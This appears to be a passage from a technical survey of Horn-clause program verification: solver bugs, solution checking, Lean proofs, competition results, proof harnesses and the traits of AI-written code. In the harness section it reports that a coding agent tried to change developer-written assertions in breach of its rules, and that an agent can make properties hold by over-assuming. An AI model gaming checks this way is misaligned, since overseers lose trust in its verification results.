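Several of the bugs had little to do with the search for invariants. Golem marks auxiliary variables with the prefix "aux" when it reads a file, but it did not mark those it added during preprocessing. Two variables could then get the same name, which led Golem to report an unsafe problem as safe. In Spacer, a step that removes irrelevant parts of a problem also removed relevant ones. One Eldarica bug was in Princess, the SMT solver that Eldarica uses. It had probably been there since about 2010, and HornGator needed weeks of testing to trigger it.

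These bugs came from deliberately unusual inputs, so their number doesn't measure how often solvers err on ordinary problems. An earlier testing tool, HornFuzz, had found several bugs that made Spacer return invalid solutions. Kaindlstorfer and colleagues noticed that substituting the solution into the clauses reveals five of these bugs even on unmodified competition problems.

### Rechecking the solutions

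The competition introduced such a check in 2025. After the substitution, a script writes a single formula that is true exactly when some clause fails. If an SMT solver answers "unsat" for that formula, this confirms the CHC solver's "sat" answer.

Three CHC solvers supplied solutions, and Ernst and colleagues checked them with three SMT solvers:

| CHC solver | Solutions | Confirmed by Z3 | Confirmed by cvc5 | Confirmed by Princess |
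|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldarica | 3,893 | 3,365 | 140 | 2,878 |
| Golem | 1,457 | 1,457 | 1,365 | 1,091 |
| Theta | 653 | 615 | 641 | 563 |

Z3 confirmed every solution from Golem and 86% of those from Eldarica. The other 528 Eldarica solutions may still be correct, because an SMT solver can run out of time or reject the notation. Ernst and colleagues suspect a fault in their tool chain where cvc5 confirmed only 140 solutions. Valid solutions can fail the check too, since cvc5 confirmed at least 26 Theta solutions that Z3 did not. A solution counts in the competition if at least one SMT solver confirms it.

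The check didn't cover every "sat" answer. Eldarica gave 4,637 in the published results, 744 more than the number of solutions in the table. The two confirmation rates also don't measure the solvers' relative quality, because Golem's solutions are mostly about integers, whereas many of Eldarica's involve arrays and ADTs.

The choice of SMT solver for the check also matters. Eldarica relies on Princess, so a bug in Princess could produce a wrong solution and also let it pass the check. Spacer relies on Z3 in the same way. PyCHC, the Python framework by Becchi and colleagues, therefore uses independent SMT solvers. These solvers can also output a proof of their answer, and a separate proof checker examines each step. The user then has to trust the checker, which is usually much simpler than the solver.

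PyCHC also validates "unsat" answers, using a method from *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Horn Solving* (Otoni, Blicha and colleagues, 2025). The paper says that validating these answers has received little attention. CHC-COMP didn't attempt it in 2025 because solvers have no common format for derivations. A wrong "unsat" wastes a developer's time by sending them to look for a bug that doesn't exist.

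### Proofs checked in Lean

*Flex*, the Horn solver by Khan and colleagues, produces its proofs inside Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematical proofs in which a small core, the kernel, checks every step. Flex can replace an unknown predicate with a definition only if it also gives the kernel a proof that the replacement is justified.

For predicates that don't depend on themselves, Flex can construct the proof without any search. Consider the part of a program that finds how many bytes a character c needs in UTF-8. Its four branches give clauses for an unknown predicate W, where W(w, c) means that the width is w:

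- c < 128 → W(1, c)
- 128 ≤ c < 2,048 → W(2, c)
- 2,048 ≤ c < 65,536 → W(3, c)
- 65,536 ≤ c → W(4, c)

Flex defines W(w, c) as the disjunction of the four cases:

(c < 128 ∧ w = 1) ∨ (128 ≤ c < 2,048 ∧ w = 2) ∨ (2,048 ≤ c < 65,536 ∧ w = 3) ∨ (65,536 ≤ c ∧ w = 4)

To prove the second clause, Flex selects the second case, uses the clause's premise for the condition on c, and checks that 2 = 2. The position of each clause determines its proof. Khan and colleagues ran Flex on 1,275 sets of clauses with such predicates, and it eliminated the predicates in 99.8% of them. Two general proof-search tools for Lean, grind and aesop, did so in 32% and 33% with the same definitions and resource limits.

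Loops need invariants, and Flex has two ways to find them. It can filter instances of templates, as the Rust checker Flux does, and prove in Lean that the remaining ones hold. It can also send the clauses to Spacer or Eldarica, translate the answer back into Lean, and prove that it satisfies the original clauses. If a bug makes one of these solvers return a wrong invariant, Lean rejects the proof, so the attempt fails instead of producing a false proof.

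Flex proved 98.0% of the clause sets that came from refinement type checkers. Programmers who use these checkers have usually written refined types for their functions, and these types act as procedure summaries. Many of the unknowns left for the solver to find are local facts like the width of a character. The result is good evidence that Lean can check this kind of proof at scale, but much weaker evidence about code without annotations.

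### Errors in the translation

All these checks begin with the clauses, so none of them can reveal a front end's mistakes. An extreme case is easy to construct. Suppose a front end makes a mistake with the precondition of the s = 2n loop, and the start clause becomes

n ≥ 0 ∧ n < 0 ∧ i = 0 ∧ s = 0 → Inv(n, i, s)

No values satisfy the start clause's premises, so that clause holds even if a solver defines Inv as "false". The other two clauses then hold because Inv is one of their premises. This solution would be valid even if the loop added 3 to s instead of 2. Z3, a proof checker and Lean's kernel would all correctly accept it, because it solves the clauses.

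One simple test is to add an assertion that must fail, such as `assert False` after the loop, and see whether the solver reports it. With the faulty start clause, the solver would answer "safe". This test catches code that the front end has accidentally made unreachable, but not an obligation that the front end has omitted, such as an overflow check.

An "unsafe" answer is easier to check against the real program than a "safe" one. Its derivation provides concrete inputs, and running the compiled program on them tests the solver and the front end together, whereas no single run can do this for a "safe" answer.

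Every problem in the competition is already a file of clauses, so the competition doesn't test front ends. A program that uses a language feature no front end can translate never becomes a benchmark problem, so it doesn't lower any solver's success rate.

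## From benchmark programs to real projects

A competition task comes ready to run, with a program (usually a single file), a property to check, and the expected answer. Real projects have many source files, a build procedure, external libraries, and functions that rely on unwritten assumptions about their callers. Someone has to turn part of a project into a task before any verifier, CHC-based or not, can start.

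### What a harness contains

A harness is the code that prepares a function for verification. According to *HarnessForge* (Beyer, Chien and colleagues, 2026), it has to create inputs that can have any value, replace missing functions with models, assume the preconditions, call the function and assert the postconditions.

Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, give an example for a function `add`, which increases a counter. In slightly simplified form, the harness is:

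```
short toAdd(short v) {            // model of a function in the project
    short r = nondet_short();
    assume((0 <= r && r <= RANGE) ||
           (v == SHRT_MIN && r == -RANGE));
    return r;
}

int main(void) {
    gc.noi = nondet_short();      // global state
    gc.cv  = nondet_short();
    add(nondet_short());          // function under verification
}
```

Here `nondet_short` returns an arbitrary 16-bit integer, and `assume` discards every run where its condition is false. The function `add` calls `toAdd` to convert its argument into an amount, and then asserts that the counter has grown by between 0 and RANGE. The assertion usually holds, but `toAdd` overflows for the smallest 16-bit integer, −32,768, and can then return −RANGE. If the model left out that case, the verifier would miss a real bug. A model that allowed every return value would be sound but would cause false alarms.

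A front end for Horn clauses would translate the model into

(0 ≤ r ≤ RANGE) ∨ (v = −32,768 ∧ r = −RANGE) → ToAdd(v, r)

The handwritten model is in effect a procedure summary, so an obligation that relies on it no longer counts as discharged automatically. If the source code of `toAdd` is available, the front end can translate the function's body instead and let the solver find the summary. A function without source code, such as one in a closed library, needs a model.

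### Horn clause verifiers in SV-COMP 2026

Unlike CHC-COMP, SV-COMP gives verifiers source code, so it also tests their front ends. The 2026 edition had 36,402 tasks in C and 1,731 in Java, and allowed 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each, according to Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (2026). A verifier earns two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation, but loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. In many categories, it must also produce a witness, such as the invariant it found, and earns points only if a separate tool confirms the witness.

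The largest group of C tasks, 14,375 in all, asks whether a program can violate an assertion. CPAchecker won this group by solving 8,053 of them, or 56%. Korn and Hornix, which translate C into Horn clauses, entered only parts of it. Korn took part in seven of the 14 categories, with 3,405 tasks, and Hornix in three, with 1,057. SV-COMP (2026) lists these scores:

| Category | Maximum | Korn | Hornix | Best regular entrant |
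|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 1,319 | 730 | 290 | aise, 982 |
| Recursion | 278 | 112 | 134 | Symbiotic, 150 |
| Constraint problems | 179 | 132 | 137 | ESBMC, 156 |
| Arrays | 741 | 152 | – | Symbiotic, 215 |
| Control flow | 119 | 54 | – | CPAchecker, 63 |
| Event-driven programs | 2,046 | 458 | – | CPAchecker, 1,216 |
| Sequentialised concurrent programs | 770 | 43 | – | CPAchecker, 531 |

The last column leaves out tools without an active team and tools that only combine other verifiers.

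The scores combine proofs and violations, but they still limit how many proofs there could have been. Of the 764 loop tasks, 555 are safe. If Korn gave no wrong answers, its 730 points correspond to between 261 and 365 confirmed proofs, or roughly half to two thirds of the safe programs. The same calculation for arrays gives between 20 and 76 proofs out of 314. Korn still came second among the regular entrants there, which suggests that nearly all of them found proofs about arrays difficult.

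Hornix did better than Korn on recursion and came fairly close to the best score there. Korn fell furthest behind on the event-driven and sequentialised programs. These programs tend to have many branches and a lot of state that persists between iterations, so an invariant may have to relate many variables.

Neither tool entered the categories for floating-point numbers, heap data or bit-vectors. They also did not enter the separate groups for overflow and memory safety, so the competition has no results for either tool on proof obligations about run-time errors in C.

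JayHorn, the CHC-based verifier for Java, earned 199 of 1,286 points on assertions, but its overall score was −2,472. The overall score also includes 745 tasks on whether a program can throw a runtime exception, so JayHorn must have given many wrong answers there. Wrong proofs are possible only for the 33 programs that really can throw one, so they can explain less than half of the lost points. The rest must come from false alarms. JayHorn's translation of the heap is known to cause false alarms, but the scores aren't enough to tell whether it caused these.

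The competition also tried out SV-LIB, a new format for verification tasks whose semantics are defined much more precisely than those of C or Java, which leaves less room for translation errors in a verifier. PySvLib-CHC, a new CHC-based tool, scored 78 out of 391, compared with 133 for CPAchecker and 165 for SvLibChecker. The organisers had announced the category shortly before the deadline, so these scores are weak evidence of what a mature tool could do.

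### Tasks from real software

The competition includes tasks from real software, and the results vary widely. For overflow in C, UParalizer solved 6,700 of the 8,218 tasks in the main group, or 82%. In a separate category of 65 overflow tasks from BusyBox, a collection of Unix command-line tools, no verifier scored more than 14 of the 100 points. On 29 overflow tasks from GNU Coreutils, a similar collection, the best verifier scored 4 of 58 points, for two proofs.

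But Mopsa scored 50 out of 54 on overflow tasks from uthash, a small hash-table library, and 3,456 out of 4,440 on assertions in Linux device drivers. It gave no wrong answers on tasks from real systems, so it must have proved at least 1,630 of the 2,122 safe driver tasks. Mopsa is an abstract interpreter, which infers only certain kinds of facts, such as the range of a variable. Flux's templates restrict its search in a similar way. Code from a real system can therefore be easy to verify if someone has already prepared the task and the proof needs only simple facts.

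HarnessForge automates part of the work of preparing such tasks. An engineer writes the harness and says which functions to call. HarnessForge then runs the project's build command, records how the compiler was called, collects the necessary source files and combines them into one file. It then removes every type, variable and function that the task doesn't use. Beyer and colleagues used it to create 949 tasks from three projects: AWS C Common, a C library from Amazon; GNU Coreutils; and the Intel TDX Module, firmware that isolates virtual machines from the rest of a computer.

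They ran six verifiers on the tasks, with the competition's limits. The table shows how many correct results each produced:

| Verifier | AWS C Common (20) | Coreutils (93) | Intel TDX (836) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 2 | 0 | 93 |
| CPAchecker | 20 | 27 | 146 |
| ESBMC | 17 | 46 | 35 |
| Mopsa | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 20 | 16 | 0 |

The AWS tasks averaged 260 lines of code, the Coreutils tasks 1,159 and the TDX tasks 6,247. The best result fell from 100% on the AWS tasks to 49% on Coreutils and 17% on TDX. Size can't be the only reason, because the tasks also differ in the properties checked and the language features used.

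Even 146 is too high as a measure of how much the tools proved about the firmware. According to SV-COMP, 658 of the 836 TDX tasks contain a violation and 178 are safe. In the competition, CPAchecker had the highest score on these tasks, with 71 points and no wrong answers, so it had at most 35 confirmed proofs.

Across all six verifiers, removing unused definitions added 90 correct results and lost two. In 85 of the 90 cases, the verifier had previously failed because it couldn't parse code that could never run in the task. Before the removal, CPAchecker solved none of the AWS or Coreutils tasks, and UAutomizer solved only two.

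The firmware also needed manual changes. Most verifiers don't support inline assembly, so an engineer at Intel added a setting that replaces it with equivalent C code. The harness could then use either that code or other models of the hardware. If the C code behaves differently from the assembly, the proof may not hold for the firmware that actually runs.

Neither Korn nor Hornix entered any of the competition's categories for real software systems, so there are no competition results for them on these tasks.

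### Short programs from GitHub

Even small programs can be hard to verify. ARG-V turns Java code from public GitHub repositories into tasks for the SV-COMP verification competition. It selects files that contain at least one if-statement on a number, removes dependencies outside the standard Java library, and makes unknown values symbolic. In *Demonstrating ARG-V's Generation of Realistic Java Benchmarks for SV-COMP*, Moloney, Dyer and Sherman (2026) describe 68 programs they made this way, with assertions they added by hand. The programs average 42 lines, the same as the competition's existing Java programs.

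They compared four verifiers on the old and new programs, with two minutes of processor time per run. The verifiers left 53% of the new tasks undecided, compared with 26% of the old ones. Recall, which here means the share of true properties that a verifier confirmed, fell from 0.55 to 0.27. These averages hide large differences between tools:

| Verifier | Undecided, old programs | Undecided, new programs | Recall, old programs | Recall, new programs |
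|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBMC | 18% | 22% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GDart | 37% | 63% | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| MLB | 18% | 22% | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Java Ranger | 32% | 88% | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Moloney and colleagues suspect that GDart, for one, may be overfitted to the existing benchmark programs. Developers see the competition tasks in advance and can fix whatever fails on them, so some tuning is expected. The cause is still unknown. Many of the programs the verifiers failed on branch repeatedly on unknown floating-point values, but the same tools do well on older programs with floating-point arithmetic. Length and library functions don't explain the difference either.

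The new programs are also easier than ordinary Java in some respects. Moloney and colleagues avoided complex data structures, and they left out recursion because in their experience it often leads to timeouts. A random Java file would also keep its external dependencies. The sample is small, with 68 programs from one selection process. On the other hand, a longer time limit might have helped the slower tools.

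### How projects use bounded model checkers

Some projects keep proof harnesses alongside their code and check them regularly. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,005 of these harnesses in 24 open-source projects. The C projects use the bounded model checker CBMC, and the Rust projects use Kani.

The harnesses are short, with a median of seven lines, but they often restrict what the tool checks. Of the 2,005 setups, 63% state preconditions, 54% set loop bounds and 31% replace functions with models. Only three projects contain any loop invariants. The median of the largest loop bound in each setup is two.

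A proof with a small loop bound can still be complete. All 24 projects use unwinding assertions, which fail if a loop could run for more iterations than the bound allows. If these assertions pass, the proof covers every run that the harness permits. But the harness may permit only short inputs. If it limits a buffer to 16 bytes, for example, the tool can prove that a loop over the buffer is safe only for buffers of up to 16 bytes.

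Within these limits, 97% of the 2,005 proofs finished, including 52 that needed a larger budget. The median time was 0.62 seconds. We can't expect the same success rate for an arbitrary function, because developers keep the harnesses that work. One project, for example, had turned off 12 proofs because they were too slow.

Kolyakov and colleagues also measured how much code the proofs cover. The median setup covers 98% of the lines within its own scope. But the projects contain between 35 and 12,570 functions, and the proofs together cover between 1 and 264 functions per project. The proofs can cover nearly all of a small library but cover only a small part of a large project.

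A proof can also succeed because the harness is wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues found mistakes in the specifications of 35 harnesses, and 34 of these passed anyway. One, from a Rust library for low-level hardware access, is roughly:

```
let p = addr != A || addr != B;
assume(p == panic_mode);
```

A and B are different constants, so no address can equal both, and p is always true. In the part of the proof where the program should not panic, `panic_mode` is false. The assumption then rules out every input, so the tool reports success without checking anything. A CHC solver would do the same, as with the contradictory start clause in the previous section.

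### Harnesses written by agents

If harnesses are short but take time to write, a coding agent might be able to write them. Shanmuganathan and colleagues tested this on curl, a data-transfer program and library with about 630,000 lines of code, and on libuv, an asynchronous input/output library. They chose three bugs that developers had already fixed, each of which violated an assertion already in the code. The agent got the name of the function and had to write the harness without changing the project.

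The proposed method checks the agent's work in two ways. The soundness guard tests whether each model allows everything the original function can do. In the `toAdd` example, it would reject a model that leaves out the case of −32,768. The precision guard examines reported violations and sends the harness back if one comes from a model that is too permissive. In the case study, this stopped 11 false alarms.

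With the agent's harnesses, CBMC found all three bugs. It also proved the corrected libuv code safe, but reached no conclusion on either of the two corrected curl functions. When Shanmuganathan and colleagues gave the same harnesses to CPAchecker and UAutomizer, both tools found the libuv bug, but neither found a bug in curl. Both tools had difficulty with unsupported C constructs and library functions.

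The agent sometimes got stuck in loops, and it broke the rules by trying to change assertions the developers had written. Shanmuganathan and colleagues had restricted it to a separate directory, but these attempts show why an agent shouldn't control both the harness and the property. An agent can also make a property true by assuming too much in the harness. The soundness guard checks models of functions, but it can't always determine whether the assumed starting states include every state that occurs in the real program.

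Three bugs are too few to estimate a success rate. They were also a favourable choice, since the assertions already existed and the researchers knew which functions to examine.

### What carries over to Horn clauses

Most tools in these studies are not CHC-based. HarnessForge's six verifiers include bounded model checkers, a symbolic executor and an abstract interpreter. Three of the four verifiers in the ARG-V study use symbolic execution, and the fourth, JBMC, is a bounded model checker. Whether a result also applies to CHC solvers depends on what caused it.

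The missing environment causes the same problem for every kind of tool. A CHC solver can infer a precondition from the calls in the clauses, as it did for the recursive Fibonacci function. But the callers of a library function are often in other projects, so no clause describes them. The solver then has to allow every input, including ones the function was never meant to handle, so it may report violations that the function's developers would not consider bugs.

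Unsupported language features probably matter even more for CHC-based verifiers, because their front ends are less mature. There is no direct measurement for them, but CPV is a good comparison because it also depends on a front end that turns the whole program into a logical description. CPV translates C programs into sequential circuits, a format from hardware design, and passes these to existing hardware model checkers. Chien, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit-Based Program Verification*, tried it on more than 16,000 competition tasks and could translate just over 70%. Most of the failures came from front-end limits that more engineering could fix. These tasks had been prepared for verifiers, so code straight from a project is likely to do worse.

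The effect of size is harder to predict. CPAchecker and UAutomizer use interpolation to find invariants, much as Eldarica does, and UAutomizer solved none of the TDX tasks. This suggests a CHC solver would have difficulty with them too. But procedure summaries might give it an advantage over bounded model checkers, which usually copy a function at each call. Shared global state would reduce that advantage.

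Loop bounds are the clearest example of a limit that need not apply to CHC solvers. Of the 57 proof setups that didn't finish in the study by Kolyakov and colleagues, 22 involved features such as unbounded loops, recursion or buffers of arbitrary size. Unrolling these takes a lot of computation, but a CHC solver doesn't have to unroll them. For a loop that scans a buffer, the usual invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n covers every length, so the harness would not need to limit the buffer to 16 bytes.

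The ARG-V results are the least certain to carry over. Symbolic execution can perform poorly as the number of paths through a program grows, and repeated branches add to that growth. A CHC solver describes many paths with one predicate, so it may avoid this problem. It would still have to reason about floating-point numbers, for which CHC-COMP has no track.

The developers of a CHC-based verifier for C could settle some of these questions by running it on the 949 HarnessForge tasks, which are public and follow SV-COMP conventions. They would need to count parsing failures separately from timeouts, because a better invariant search can fix only the timeouts.

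## What AI coding systems write

The HarnessForge tasks are all in C, as are most of the source programs researchers have used to test CHC-based verifiers. Coding agents mostly write in other languages, and much of their code handles data that integer clauses can't describe.

### Languages

In September 2026, coding agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes), up from 17% in March, according to company data reported by Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

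For a breakdown by language, Zi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPack*, collected 1.8 million code edits that three agents made in public projects between April and October 2025. The table shows each language's share of the edited files, and the verifiers for that language that produce Horn clauses:

| Language | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | CHC-based verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 16% | 16% | 18% | a research prototype |
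| Python | 10% | 18% | 3% | none known |
| JavaScript | 6% | 11% | 8% | none known |
| Go | 2% | 2% | under 1% | none known |
| C | 2% | 1% | 1% | SeaHorn, Korn, TriCera, Hornix |
| Java | 1% | 2% | 1% | JayHorn |
| Rust | 1% | 1% | under 1% | RustHorn, Thrust, Flux |

Most of the remaining files contain data, documentation, configuration or code in other languages. Files in the first three languages outnumber those in C, Java and Rust by roughly nine to one. *Agentic Much?* (2026) also found TypeScript first in a random sample of 790 commits by Claude Code, with 213 commits to Python's 102. This partly reflects the languages people use anyway. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that TypeScript became the most-used language on the platform in August 2025.

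Other samples are less lopsided. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) searched 22,854 repositories for the two most common kinds of agent instruction file and found at least one in 41% of TypeScript projects, 33% of Rust projects, 24% of Python projects and 13% of C projects. By this measure, agent-using projects in TypeScript, Python and JavaScript outnumber those in C, Java and Rust by only about three to one. Rust is the most promising of these languages for automatic verification, because its developers use agents a lot and its borrowing rules remove much of the aliasing problem.

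Python, JavaScript and TypeScript appear to have no maintained CHC front end. PyCHC, despite its name, doesn't translate Python programs. The closest tool is Refined TypeScript, a research prototype from 2016 that infers refinement types for part of TypeScript from templates, much as Flux does for Rust. Python has other kinds of verifiers, such as the bounded model checker ESBMC, which accepts a subset of the language, and the deductive verifier Nagini.

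A front end for a shared intermediate format can sometimes cover several languages. SeaHorn reads LLVM code, which compilers also produce from C++, Rust and Swift, although it would still need models of each language's runtime library. This approach doesn't help much with Python or JavaScript, because an interpreter or just-in-time compiler usually runs them, and the meaning of an operation depends on types known only at run time. A language model could translate the program into C, but the proof would then apply only to the translation.

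### Size, branching and recursion

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions from more than 34,000 GitHub repositories with AI-written versions. They gave each model a function's signature and its docstring, which is a short description of what the function does, and asked for the code. Three models wrote a version of every function. These are the averages:

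| Language | Lines, human | Lines, AI | Cyclomatic complexity, human | Cyclomatic complexity, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points in a function, such as if-statements and loops, plus one. The AI-written Python functions therefore had about one and a half decision points each, and many probably had no loops.

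The AI-written code that Improta and colleagues studied is about half the size of the human code. They also describe it as having roughly half the branching, but its average complexity is between 55% and 61% of the human averages. Individual models vary widely. In C, DeepSeek-Coder averaged 33% of the human complexity, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B averaged 78%.

The models were also old or small by the standards of 2026. The OpenAI model for Python and Java was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Improta and colleagues tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks that had caused problems for the earlier ones. Its functions were 99% as long as the human versions in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. These tasks aren't typical, but the results suggest that very short functions may be characteristic of earlier models.

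An earlier study, *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite for Python. It had 11 models solve 200 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with 32 attempts per problem. Every model's Python was more complex than the human solutions. In C and C++, every model except Gemma-3-27B wrote simpler code than people did.

Both results can hold because the human code is so different. Functions in popular repositories accumulate checks for bad input, special cases and configuration options. A contest entry has to work only for inputs that the problem statement allows, and nobody maintains it afterwards. The instructions also differ, because a contest problem has to spell out the special cases, while a docstring of about 25 words omits most of them, so a model can omit them too. These differences don't explain why Python and C++ differ on the same problems.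 Xu and colleagues suggest that models may be more used to solving algorithmic problems in C and C++.

Studies of whole pull requests differ on whether agents make larger changes than people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents make smaller and more local changes. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found almost no difference in the number of added lines. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 391 Java repositories, found that agents make larger changes, with a median of 93 lines against 52 for people. The studies cover different agents and projects, so none gives a general figure.

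Studies agree more closely that a typical change adds little branching. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, found that agents' pull requests change cyclomatic complexity less often than human ones. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that, among agent pull requests that received no discussion, about 60% left complexity unchanged and 37% raised it. However, agent code is more repetitive, with an average redundancy score of 0.29 in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared with 0.15 for human code. If an agent copies a procedure instead of calling the existing one, a CHC solver has to find a second summary or invariant for the copy.

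None of these studies counts loops or recursive calls in agent-written code. The nearest substitute comes from Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, who measured the reference solutions of four coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Function calls | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | 6.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.09 |
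| BigCodeBench, hard subset | 15.9 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 0.03 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.5 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 0.25 |

The values are averages per task. BigCodeBench tests the use of external libraries, so it is the closest of the four to ordinary application code. Its solutions have about three calls for every four lines and almost no recursion. If agents write similar code, a verifier would rarely have to handle recursive procedures but would constantly need specifications of library functions.

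### Common constructs and the theories they need

The next table lists common constructs alongside the support described in earlier sections. Each percentage is the best result in the corresponding track of the 2025 competition.

| Construct | Existing CHC front ends | Theory | Solver support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer loops and index arithmetic | C, Java, Rust, Solidity | LIA or bit-vectors | about 90% for integers, 48% for bit-vectors |
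| Strings and regular expressions | little support | strings, or lists of characters | no string track; 42% for ADTs |
| Hash maps | Solidity; elsewhere the front end needs a library model | arrays, often with quantifiers | 51% for arrays with linear clauses |
| Floating point | little support | floating point | no track |
| Closures and dynamic types | mainly functional languages for closures | ADTs | 42% |
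| Exceptions | Java | no special theory | depends on the rest of the program |
| Threads and async code | little support | no special theory, but a lot of shared state | weak on sequentialised programs |
| Libraries and services | only with source code or a model | depends on the model | depends on the model |

**Integers** are the best case, but the obligations depend on the programming language. Python's integers never overflow, so linear integer arithmetic (LIA) describes them exactly. An index i into a Python list of length n is valid if −n ≤ i < n, because negative indices count from the end. A loop that accidentally reads a[−1] therefore raises no error, and only a functional-correctness obligation can reveal the bug.

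JavaScript and TypeScript are more awkward. Their ordinary numbers, including loop counters, are 64-bit floating-point values. Whole numbers are exact only up to 2⁵³, where adding 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, so a loop that counts up by 1 toward a larger number never ends. Array indices are always below 2³², so a front end could safely treat a counter as an integer once it has proved that the counter stays below that limit. Reading past the end of an array gives `undefined` instead of an error, so the front end would have to add the bounds obligation itself.

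**Floating-point** arithmetic with fractions has no such shortcut. In both Python and JavaScript, 0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3 is false, although a solver for real arithmetic would prove it true. SMT solvers have a theory of floating-point numbers, but a CHC solver would also have to find invariants in that theory.

**Strings** cause more difficulty than their everyday use suggests. Suppose a Python program checks that a string contains only the digits 0 to 9 and then converts it to an integer:

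```
if re.fullmatch("[0-9]+", s):
    n = int(s)
```

A front end could represent s as a list of characters and the regular expression as a small automaton that reads the list. The solver would then have to infer that every character is a digit, which an automaton can express but a length or a sum can't. This alone wouldn't prove that the conversion succeeds, because current versions of Python by default raise an error when converting strings of more than 4,300 digits. A proof that the conversion never fails would be wrong if the model of `int` left out this limit.

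**Hash maps** fit the theory of arrays fairly well. One array can hold each key's value, and another can record whether the key is present. If the program tests `k in d` just before it reads `d[k]`, the obligation that the key exists follows directly. Facts about all entries are harder to prove. In a program that counts words, proving that every stored count is at least 1 requires a quantifier or an encoding that tracks one arbitrary key. Proving that the counts add up to the number of words requires a sum over the whole map, which the theory of arrays doesn't provide.

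**Closures and dynamic types** both have a standard translation into ADTs. A front end can replace each closure with a constructor that holds the captured variables, and each call with a case distinction over the constructors. A dynamically typed value becomes an ADT with constructors such as Int(n), Str(s) and None. Verifying x + 1 then requires proving that x isn't None or a string. Most such obligations should be easy if the program tests the type nearby, but every variable now has a tag as well as a value, which makes the solver's problem larger.

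**Exceptions** need no new theory because they are a second way for a procedure to return. The procedure's summary gets one more output that records whether and how the call failed. JayHorn translates Java's exceptions this way. In Python, almost every call and many simple operations can raise an exception, so a Python front end would generate many more exception paths.

**Async code** in JavaScript is easier than general threads, since another task can run only when the current one reaches an `await`. This function can still go wrong:

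```
async function pay(x) {
    if (balance >= x) {
        await charge(x);
        balance -= x;
    }
}
```

If the balance is 10 and the program calls pay(10) twice, the second call can pass the test while the first is waiting. Both then subtract 10, and the balance ends at −10. A front end could describe the possible balances with an unknown predicate Shared:

- **Start:** Shared(10)
- **Payment:** Shared(b) ∧ b ≥ x ∧ Shared(b′) → Shared(b′ − x)
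- **Query:** Shared(b) ∧ b < 0 → false

Here b is the balance before the wait and b′ is the balance after it. With x = 10, the payment clause gives Shared(0) and then, from b = 10 and b′ = 0, Shared(−10). If the function subtracts x before it waits, the payment clause becomes Shared(b) ∧ b ≥ x → Shared(b − x), and b ≥ 0 is a solution. The arithmetic is trivial in both versions, but generating the right clauses is harder because someone has to build the front end that does it.

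### Are simple functions easy to verify?

AI-written functions that are short and have few branches aren't necessarily easy for a solver to prove, because cyclomatic complexity has little to do with the search for invariants. A function with twenty if-statements and no loop has a complexity of 21, but its clauses are recursion-free, so it needs no inductive invariant. Two consecutive loops that each add i to a running total have a complexity of only 3, but LIA can't express an invariant that proves their results equal, as shown in the second section.

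Short functions can also have small summaries, which helps the solver. This gives AI-written code only a limited advantage, because the AI-written Python functions took 2.0 parameters on average and the human-written ones took 2.3.

A function can even become simpler by leaving out the code that would have made its proof easy:

```
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The function has a complexity of 1. Its division requires len(xs) ≠ 0, which fails for an empty list. A longer version that first checks for an empty list and returns 0 has a complexity of 2, and its obligation follows directly from that check. For the short version, the solver has to prove that no caller passes an empty list.

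Improta and colleagues believe that omissions of this kind explain much of the difference in size. They say the models leave out error handling, edge cases, configuration logic and parameter validation. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes cases where an agent's change altered how a program validates input or handles errors. In those cases, neither complexity metrics nor the location of the edits would have distinguished the agent's version from the human one.

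Calls to services move even more of the proof outside the function. This one adds up the price of an order:

```
def order_total(order_id):
    r = requests.get(f"{URL}/orders/{order_id}", timeout=5)
    total = 0
    for item in r.json()["items"]:
        total += item["price"] * item["qty"]
    return total
```

The code has one loop. If every price and quantity is non-negative, the invariant total ≥ 0 is enough to prove that the result is never negative. The loop multiplies two variables, which takes it outside linear integer arithmetic (LIA), but an SMT solver can usually prove easily that a product of non-negative numbers is non-negative.

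The other obligations depend on the service. The request can fail, the response may not be valid JSON, and the key "items" may be missing. If the service sends a price of 2 and the string "3" as the quantity, Python repeats the string to get "33", which raises an error when added to a number. A front end that allows every possible response would report all of these as violations. A verifier could prove the function safe if someone wrote a model of the service by hand, but then the proof would not be automatic.

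The contract may also be in another part of the same project. According to Rojas, 87% of pull requests that agents started changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. A verifier that checks each changed function separately would miss a change in one file that breaks an assumption in another.

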